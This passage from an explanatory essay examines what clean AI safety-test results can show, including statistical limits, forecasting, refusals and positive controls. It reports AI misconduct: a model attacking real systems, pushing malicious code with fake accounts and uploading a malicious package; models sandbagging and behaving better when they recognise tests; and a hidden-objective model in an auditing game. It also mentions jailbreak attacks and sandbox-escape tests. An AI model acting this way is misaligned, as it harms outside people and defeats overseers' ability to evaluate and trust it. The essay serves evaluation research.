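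The same researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer one question about spreading xenophobia harmfully less than once in a million tries, but would answer one rewording of it harmfully 19% of the time. A clean result on one phrasing can therefore be very weak evidence about another, even when a human reader would consider them the same question.

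### An expert's campaign counts as one trial

A human red-teamer chooses each message based on the replies to earlier ones, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed and nothing carried over. If an expert sends a hundred messages in one campaign and gets nothing harmful, it would be a mistake to enter n = 100 in the rule of three and report a limit of 3%. Kaur calls this mistake the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour.

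A single trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a campaign would elicit harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds none, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to lower the odds as much.

Now suppose the campaign is so aggressive that it succeeds against 85% of acceptable models as well as 90% of unsafe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.5, and five independent failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the first kind.

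Kaur invented these success rates to show how the formula behaves. Real ones are scarce because measuring them requires running the whole campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. Acceptable models are harder to obtain, since a tester first has to establish that they are acceptable. Without these rates, readers can't tell whether a report that "our experts spent two weeks and found nothing" is stronger evidence than any list of prompts or close to worthless.

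### Test inputs and real inputs

The rule of three sets an upper limit on the rate of harm only for inputs like those in the test. A model could in principle be harmless on everything that resembles AdvBench, and so get a clean result on it, yet be harmful on nearly everything that users send.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising, because the collection represents ordinary use, which is mostly requests for help with essays and code, while AdvBench is meant to represent attacks. No large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison, and Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing tests.

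The mismatch can also make a clean result look less reassuring than it is. Suppose one real conversation in a thousand contains a harmful request, these requests resemble the ones in AdvBench, and the model never does harm unprompted. The limit of 0.57% per harmful request then becomes a limit of about six harmful replies per million conversations. Each of these three assumptions needs its own evidence, and the second is doubtful for any attacker who has learned a jailbreak that isn't in the test.

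A developer can avoid part of this problem by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. It studied about 1.3 million conversations from successive versions of GPT-5 and compared its predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour with what happened after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10.

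For common behaviours, testing a model on past conversations is a clear improvement on using a list of invented prompts. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Past conversations may also stop being representative once a more capable model attracts new uses. For example, they won't include attacks by someone who waits for the new model before trying one.

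### Ten thousand clean prompts and a billion uses

Suppose a model produces a harmful reply once in 100,000 uses. In a test of 10,000 independent prompts, it will produce no harmful replies about 90% of the time, since 0.99999^10,000 is 0.905. If people use it a billion times in the same way, it will produce about 10,000 harmful replies.

Even a well-run test that finds nothing can leave room for many harmful replies. By the rule of three, a tester who sees 10,000 clean prompts can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful replies is below 0.03%, which still allows up to 300,000 of them in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean prompts and would still allow up to 10,000 harmful replies. To have the same confidence that there would be fewer than one harmful reply in a billion uses, the tester would need three billion clean prompts, which is more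 use than the release would get.

Whether 10,000 harmful replies in a billion is acceptable depends on what they contain. A developer might accept that many crude jokes, but not that many working instructions for a biological weapon. For harms this severe, no passive test of realistic size can show that the rate is low enough.

Even a test on real conversations can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

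### Forecasting from near-misses

A test that finds no failures can still show how close a model came to failing. Two models may both refuse a request, though one was almost certain to refuse and the other nearly answered. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such near-misses to predict failures that a test was too small to find.

They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most prompts have a tiny one. The researchers look at the riskiest prompts and ask how the top value grows as the number of prompts increases. They found that it tends to follow a simple law. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

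log(−log Q(n)) = c − k × log(n),

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

A test with no failures can still be used to forecast when failures will start. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts and none produces harm, but one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. As the number of prompts rises tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The law predicts that it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then produce harm about 0.2% of the time, the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest in a million about 6.5%.

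Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Low forecasts are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers.

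In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, or a telling keyword within it, instead of sampling replies. This calculation takes a single step of computation, but it understates the danger because a model can give the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for the keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt's success rate would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

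Estimating tiny probabilities by ordinary sampling takes a very large number of samples. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. If the altered model is a thousand times more likely than the original to write a certain harmful reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have.

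They also used their estimates to predict the worst case among prompts they had held back, with good results. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request would have had rewordings in both groups. The experiment shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but new subjects would be a harder test.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a program that estimates the probability of extreme replies without access to the model's weights. The program sends a batch of prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates variations on them and repeats the process. If it keeps the top tenth each time, a reply that first becomes typical after three rounds has a probability of about one in a thousand. The program worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and needed as few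 as 200 replies.

This approach needs a detector that gives graded scores, because the program has to rank replies by how close they came to the behaviour. Eshra and colleagues measured the length and repetitiveness of replies, for which closeness is easy to define. A detector that returns only 0 or 1 for harm would give the program no intermediate scores to improve on. The researchers also warn against reading the probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because the prompts are strings of words chosen by a formula.

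Forecasts from near-misses rest on assumptions that we can't check from a clean result. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that users don't adapt to the model's replies. They have checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, but a billion uses is a million times the size of a 1,000-prompt test. The law also describes risk that rises smoothly from one prompt to the next. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase, or only when its input doesn't look like a test, the other prompts may show no near-misses, and the forecast will miss the risk just as the test did.

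## When the unsafe behaviour never appears during the test

Even a perfect detector will find nothing if the model does nothing unsafe during the test. The model may be safe, but it may also be incapable of the unsafe behaviour, refuse to show what it can do, or recognise the test and act differently.

### Agents that avoid harm by accident

A phone agent is an AI system that operates a phone's apps by tapping, swiping and typing. Suppose a user asks one to download a song, but the app shows a page requiring a paid subscription. A safe agent stops and asks the user, while an unsafe one taps the subscribe button. An agent that can't make sense of the screen may tap an empty corner and, like the safe agent, not spend the user's money.

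In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues collected 700 risky moments like this one from real phone interactions in more than 130 apps. They gave eight agents the user's instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and asked for the next action. They sorted the actions into safe, unsafe and useless ones, such as scrolling when the agent needed to press a button. A test that checks only for harm would pass the useless actions along with the safe ones.

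The table gives the results for the 684 moments that the researchers could score automatically. The last column adds the safe and useless actions together.

| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 75.4% |
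| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 71.5% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 65.2% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 58.5% |

AutoGLM would rank second on harmlessness alone, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it chose the safe action less than a third as often as Gemini did. It also had the lowest success rate of the eight on ordinary phone tasks, at 27%, compared with 48% for the next lowest.

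AutoGLM took a relevant action, safe or unsafe, in only 28.5% of the moments, and a third of those actions were unsafe. If a later version took a relevant action every time, and a third were still unsafe, its unsafe rate would rise from 9.5% to 33%. This projection is rough because the screens AutoGLM can already handle may not be typical of the rest.

Greater ability doesn't reliably bring better judgement. Kimi 2.5 and MAI-UI 8B both succeeded on 48.7% of ordinary tasks, but Kimi chose the safe action more than twice as often.

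Tang and colleagues treat useless actions as a sign of inability. They have some evidence for this, since useless actions became more common when they removed the agents' view of the screen. But the category includes every action that matches neither the safe answer nor the unsafe one. An agent that leaves the subscription page may have got lost, or may have decided not to pay. Two experts who independently labelled 158 of the agents' outputs agreed on 86% of them, so some cases were debatable even for people.

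A model can rightly pass a dangerous-capability test because it is unable to do the dangerous thing, but that is a poor reason to credit it with good judgement, since the next version may be able to do it.

### Two clean results with different causes

UK AISI came across the same problem after a serious incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to software that a real developer maintained, and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it, which the developer never did.

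Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios at UK AISI to find out how common this was (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Each scenario gives a model a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also read the model's written reasoning to see why it stopped when it did.

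| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
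| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had clean results, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles. In another experiment, the researchers simulated the original incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and had other models continue from there. With many of the obstacles already removed, GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack, while Opus 5.5 did not.

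The recreated incident may have exaggerated GPT-5.5's willingness to attack, because it presented the model with an attack already under way. Even so, the absence of attacks by GPT-5.5 in the 100 scenarios is weak evidence of restraint. A test's limits can also keep unsafe behaviour from appearing. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before a scenario ended, and the researchers think it might have attacked more often in longer runs.

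### Refusals in dangerous-capability tests

A model that refuses a hacking puzzle never submits the secret string, so it gets the same score as a model that tried and failed. This makes it look less capable and therefore safer.

Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 hacking puzzles but refuses 50 of the 100, regardless of difficulty. It solves 30 of the other 50 and scores 30%. An attacker who gets past the refusals would have a model that solves 60%. If the developer trains the next model to refuse more often, its score may fall even though its hacking skills have improved.

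UK AISI faced this problem when it tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, a sealed-off environment, without setting off a monitor. In *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. UK AISI left these refusals out of the success rate. In the most weakly protected sandbox, the model succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

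If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have given a success rate of about 16%, and the increase over earlier models would have nearly vanished. Leaving refusals out measures ability better, but it assumes the model would have done about as well in the runs it refused.

Developers can address this more directly by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which seldom refuses. Anthropic used one, with reduced safety training, to test how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign. It was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. With the ordinary versions, the company couldn't have been sure whether differences in the results came from the models' capabilities or from their tendency to refuse.

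A helpful-only version is still a different model from the one the public gets, and its training may have changed its skills as well as its willingness. Outside testers may not have access to one. They can instead treat refusals as missing results and report a range, if the software hasn't already scored the refusals as zeros. In the example, the model solved 30 puzzles, failed 20 and refused 50, so its true success rate could be from 30% to 80%.

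### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In a capability test, it may do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases, the test understates the danger.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated Meta's model Muse Spark. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model named Apollo in its reasoning, called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and underperformed to preserve its chance of being deployed.

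Published figures on evaluation awareness measure different things. The highest is in a report that UK AISI released in December 2026 with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's description of the report, in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure includes every run in which the model raised the question, regardless of what it concluded or did next.

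*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises a stricter measure, used in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines each transcript from an automated audit using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of the test to "a concrete choice or action the model takes". Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

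Reading a model's internal activity matters because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that when Anthropic examined an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it found unwritten suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among the limitations.

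A model can wonder whether it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway, so awareness alone doesn't show that its behaviour changed. The 43% figure comes closer to showing a change because it covers only cases where the awareness was linked to a choice, but that choice could make the behaviour better or worse. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction of the effect nor its size.

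*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that awareness of being tested can make a model try to pass the test, but can also make it comply more readily with harmful requests if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. The effect varied between models.

Järviniemi and colleagues counted suspicion that the surroundings were simulated separately from suspicion that someone was testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended. The first may lead a model to behave worse than it would in reality, so the test could exaggerate the danger, while the second may lead it to behave better, which could hide the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%.

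A model's awareness of being tested could greatly affect the result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, it misbehaves in only 0.8% of runs overall, and a test of 100 runs has a 45% chance of showing no misbehaviour.

The tester could compare the runs with and without suspicion, but would have only about four without. All four would be clean 41% of the time. Those four might also differ from the others in other ways, such as being unusually easy.

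Researchers can get much better evidence than a count of suspicious remarks by changing the model's awareness of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the model then misbehaved more, especially by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it, though the effect was "not enormous". But suppressing internal activity could also disturb something else, such as the model's general caution, so researchers need to check that suppressing unrelated activity doesn't have the same effect.

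### Why newer models behaved better after the Mythos 5 incident

On October 23, 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI each published an analysis of the Mythos 5 incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both analyses found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared and that newer models did much better. They disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

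UK AISI's doubt comes from the results of its 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 rarely considered whether it was in an alignment test (2% of runs), but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models showed much more awareness on both measures. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they "cannot confidently attribute" the drop in attacks to better alignment.

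Anthropic had set out evidence for its view in September, in an assessment of four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. In the worst of these, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. In Anthropic's simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

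Anthropic also studied what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. Mythos 5, for instance, kept stating that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined in its released models. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training also reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from that training.

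This is useful evidence because Anthropic changed the training itself rather than only comparing old models with new ones. But the experiment measured biased reasoning, not attacks, and a model that recognises tests might reason more carefully in that test too. Anthropic presents the explanation as a hypothesis. It is also cautious about the 30% figure, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

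Test awareness would have to be extremely common to explain the whole improvement in UK AISI's scenarios. Suppose Mythos 5.1 attacked in 60% of the runs where it suspected nothing, matching Mythos 5, and never attacked when it suspected a test. It would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 0.3%. That is possible, since a model can suspect a test without writing so, but a combination of better training and greater awareness seems more likely.

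Even if training explains most of the improvement, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3% of runs in UK AISI's scenarios, but took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's simulation. It also frequently continued the attack when UK AISI recreated the original incident. A developer who saw only the 0.3% result might have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

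Rerunning the 100 scenarios on the newer models with their awareness suppressed would help settle the disagreement. If the attack rate stayed near zero, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger.

### Positive controls

A biologist who tests samples for a virus also tests one that is known to contain it, called a positive control. If the control comes back negative, something is wrong with the chemicals or the machine, and the biologist can't rely on any negative result from that batch.

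As a second safeguard, many COVID-19 tests looked for a human gene in every swab. If the laboratory found neither the virus nor the human gene, it reported the result as invalid, because the swab had probably collected too little material.

AI testers can use replies already known to be harmful to check only the detector's recall. To check the whole test, including the inputs and the settings, they have to run it on a model they know to be unsafe. If the test finds nothing wrong with that model, a clean result for another model is very weak evidence that the other model is safe.

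The equivalent of the human gene is a harmless task that needs the same skills as the harmful one. For the phone agent, the tester could add a case where the user has already approved the subscription. If the agent can't find the button in that case, its failure to press the button without approval is no evidence of good judgement.

### How much 18 catches out of 20 can show

Suppose a tester runs a safety test on 20 models known to be unsafe, and the test flags 18 of them. The estimated whole-test detection rate is 90%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

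The strength of the evidence from a later clean result is therefore uncertain too. The table uses the earlier formula for updating the odds, again with a 5% chance of flagging a safe model and a 20% prior chance that the new model is unsafe.

| True detection rate | A clean result divides the odds by | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 68.3% (lower end) | 3 | 7.7% |
| 90% (best estimate) | 9.5 | 2.6% |
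| 98.8% (upper end) | nearly 80 | 0.3% |

To get a single answer, the tester can average over the possible detection rates. If every rate was equally likely before the 20 trials, the chance that the test misses the next unsafe model is (2 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2), or 13.6%. A clean result then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 7, compared with 9.5 under the simple estimate of a 90% detection rate.

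The tester also needs some safe models to measure how often the test flags them by mistake, but an error in that figure matters much less when the test finds nothing. If the test flagged one of 20 safe models, its actual false alarm rate for whole models could be from 0.1% to 25%. If the test detects 90% of unsafe models, a clean result would still divide the odds that a model is unsafe by between 7.5 and 10.

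Even if a detector caught all 20 unsafe models in a test, the 95% interval for its detection rate would extend down to 83%. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 95%, the tester would need to catch 59 unsafe models in a row. Few testers have 59 unsafe models, and those who do have probably made them from the same few originals by similar methods. As with related prompts, 59 similar models provide less information than 59 independent ones.

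### Auditing games

Researchers usually get an unsafe model by making one. In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which are the programs that score a model's replies during training. Many of these errors were invented. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

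Four teams had three days to investigate, and three worked out the hidden objective. The fourth team did not. It could only send the model messages and had no access to its internal workings or training data. Most outside testers have similarly limited access.

Three out of four is a very imprecise estimate of the detection rate, with a 95% interval from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model with the same fault, so the result doesn't show how many other kinds of fault auditors would find. Since the teams had no safe model to examine, the game couldn't show how often auditors would report a hidden objective that didn't exist.

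Automated auditors can repeat the game many times. Later in 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent investigate the same model without human help. A single investigation identified the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. So a single automated investigation that found nothing would have been weak evidence that the model was sound.

UK AISI used a game to evaluate ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance, and published it in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify the underperforming ones but couldn't do so reliably. Briefly training a model on a correct answer restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

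In 2026 a group that included Marks released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. The collection is large enough for researchers to compare auditing methods properly. The group found that an automated auditor's success depended heavily on how they had planted the behaviour. The auditor found it more easily in models that had learned it from invented documents than in those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour.

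### Planted faults and natural ones

The AuditBench result raises a concern about positive controls in general. If the method of planting a fault changes how easy it is to find, the detection rate for planted faults may not apply to faults that arise by accident in ordinary training.

Tests on planted faults could overestimate or underestimate how well a detector finds natural ones. Researchers often plant a fault with brief extra training on one subject, which may leave clearer traces than months of ordinary training would. But they may also train the model to deny the fault, a protection many natural faults lack. Researchers can also plant only the faults that somebody has thought of.

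The Mythos 5 incidents provide a comparison with natural faults. Anthropic audited the model before release but acknowledges that the audit "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". None of its tests had combined a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The company has since added such tests.

Mythos 5 can now serve as a positive control for other tests. A test that only asks a model what it thinks of an attack would probably have missed the fault. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the incident and added more and more evidence that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task with that same evidence, it kept attacking.

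Anthropic also used known incidents to test its searches for others. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts, and in August it found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

It was sensible to check that the scan found the four known incidents, because a scan that missed them would have been worthless. But finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%. The engineers also knew about all four when they designed the scan, so it may be better at finding similar incidents than other kinds.

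The same concern applies to UK AISI's 100 scenarios, which the researchers designed after the incident to bring out the same behaviour. The scenarios caught Mythos 5 in 60% of single runs, so three independent runs would catch it about 94% of the time. This rate may not hold for newer models, because Mythos 5 rarely suspected that it was in an alignment test. A newer model with the same fault might recognise the scenarios and behave well in all of them. To measure the detection rate for such a model, a tester would need a control model that is known to be unsafe and recognises tests about as often as the new one does.

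## Who bears the burden of proof, and what each error costs

A model gives no harmful replies in 100 independent trials, and the detector misses nothing. Two regulators who both want a harm rate below 1% can still disagree about whether to pass the model.

A trusting regulator presumes that the model meets the limit unless a test shows otherwise, so a model that gives no harmful replies passes. A sceptical regulator presumes that the model causes harm at least 1% of the time. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% would produce no harmful replies in 100 trials 37% of the time (0.99^100), so 100 clean trials don't refute that presumption. At the usual 5% standard, the sceptical regulator needs about 299 clean trials to reject it.

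A model could give harmful replies in three of 100 trials, three times the limit, and still pass the trusting regulator's test. A model exactly at the limit would give three or more about 8% of the time, which isn't rare enough to reject the presumption of safety at the 5% standard. A model that gave four harmful replies would fail.

The presumption also affects how much testing a developer wants to do. Under the trusting regulator, a developer is more likely to pass if it runs fewer trials, and is certain to pass if it runs none. The sceptical regulator won't pass a developer that runs too few.

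A sceptical test will sometimes fail a model that meets the limit, though. A model with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would produce at least one harmful reply in 299 trials about 26% of the time, and so fail. The regulator could instead allow one harmful reply in 473 trials. That gives the same protection against a model with a 1% harm rate, while the safer model fails only about 8% of the time.

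### Non-inferiority trials

Medical researchers face the same choice when they test whether a cheaper or gentler drug is much worse than an established one. An ordinary trial starts from the hypothesis that the two drugs work equally well, so a small trial tends to favour the new drug by failing to find a difference. A non-inferiority trial starts from the hypothesis that the new drug is worse by at least some margin, which the researchers choose beforehand. They call the drug non-inferior only if the data make that hypothesis implausible.

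The trial of treatments for bleeding veins that Altman and Bland criticised would have failed such a test with a margin of, say, five percentage points, because its results were compatible with a much larger difference.

The sceptical regulator's 299 trials follow the same logic, but with a fixed limit of 1% instead of a comparison drug. A developer replacing an old model could follow the drug trial more closely by showing that the new model's harm rate is at most half a percentage point higher than the old one's. If both models had a true rate of 0.5%, the developer would need roughly 2,500 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing this. The developer would also be assuming that the old model is safe, and five successive replacements could each raise the harm rate by half a point.

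A careless non-inferiority trial can pass a bad drug. If patients in both groups skip their pills, they will do equally badly, and the new drug will look as good as the old one. A safety test that finds nothing has the same weakness if its detector has poor recall, so the sceptical regulator also has to ask for evidence of recall and, ideally, a positive control.

Kaur draws a broader lesson from medicine, where early drug approvals treated a lack of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide led to requirements for larger trials with plans registered in advance. Kaur argues that medical researchers still considered trials useful but learned to calculate how much each one could show.

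### Setting the standard from the cost of each error

The 5% standard is a convention, and takes no account of what a mistake would cost. Kaur derives a standard from the costs instead. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. If a needless delay costs 1, the expected cost of releasing the model is L × P(unsafe), and the expected cost of holding it back is P(safe). Releasing is the better choice when

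L × P(unsafe) ≤ P(safe), or odds of unsafe after the test ≤ 1/L.

The odds after the test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result from an unsafe model divided by the chance of one from a safe model. The tester should therefore act on a clean result when

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (L × prior odds of being unsafe).

The table shows this rule applied at even prior odds for someone who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and for someone who considers it only twice as bad.

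| | L = 100 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable likelihood ratio | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Highest acceptable chance that the model is unsafe | 1% | 33% |
| Clean prompts needed, if "unsafe" means a 1% harm rate and "safe" means half that | 915 | 138 |
| Whole-test detection rate needed, if the test flags 5% of safe models | 99% | 52.5% |

A tester whose procedure had caught 18 of 20 unsafe models could comfortably act on a clean result at L = 2. At L = 100, the tester would have to catch 299 unsafe models in a row to show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 99%, and no tester has nearly that many independent ones.

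The evidence someone needs before release depends only on the product of L and their prior odds that the model is unsafe. Someone with L = 100 and prior odds of 1 to 50 needs as much evidence as someone with L = 2 and even odds. At L = 2, someone who initially sees a 20% chance that the model is unsafe would release it without any test, because their odds of 0.25 are already below the threshold of one half. People can therefore agree about what a test showed and still disagree about the release.

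The answer also depends on whose costs go into L. In this example, a needless delay costs the developer $10 million. An unsafe release costs the developer $20 million in refunds and lawsuits, and costs everyone else $980 million. L is 2 if the developer counts only its own losses, and 100 if it also counts everyone else's losses from an unsafe release. But a delay may also deprive users of $40 million in benefits. Counting those raises the cost of delay to $50 million and lowers L from 100 to 20.

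Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* points out that when a test used to decide whether a system is ready misses a problem, the people who suffer usually had no part in the measurement. A product team that distrusts a test can run a pilot before deciding, but a regulator often can't, so it depends more on evidence from before the release or on keeping the release reversible. Reversibility reduces the harm a mistake does, and so lowers L. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its website, but it can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

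### When another test is worth its cost

The tester can also postpone the decision and test again. A second test is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision and the expected saving exceeds the test's cost.

In the next example, a first test has found nothing, but the tester still thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. A second, independent test would flag 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. The table gives the expected harm from each choice, counting the harm from one needless delay as 1. The last column leaves out the resources needed to run the second test.

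| L | Release now | Hold back | Test again and follow the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 1.05 |

If holding the model back means a ten-week delay and the second test takes one week, the loss from running the test is about 0.1. "Inconclusive, test more" is then the best verdict by a wide margin at L = 20, and at L = 2 it is still slightly better than releasing the model.

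At L = 100, the second test isn't worth running on its own. Even if it found nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe would fall only to about 1 in 85, and the tester needs 1 in 100. But running two further independent tests and requiring both to find nothing would reduce the expected cost to 0.19, or 0.39 if the tests take a week each, compared with 0.9 for holding the model back. The tester should therefore evaluate the testing plan as a whole, because a test that isn't worth running on its own may be worth running with another.

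An inconclusive verdict also has different effects before and after a release. A new model normally stays in the laboratory while testers continue their work, so the verdict works as a temporary fail. If millions of people already use the model, the verdict works as a temporary pass unless someone suspends access.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Researchers often defend a choice of detector as conservative, but that word can refer to either error.

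*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called PAIR. One language model writes a jailbreak, then repeatedly revises it based on the target's reply and the score a detector gives that reply. To choose the detector, the researchers compared the verdicts of six candidates with expert labels on 100 replies, about half of them successful jailbreaks.

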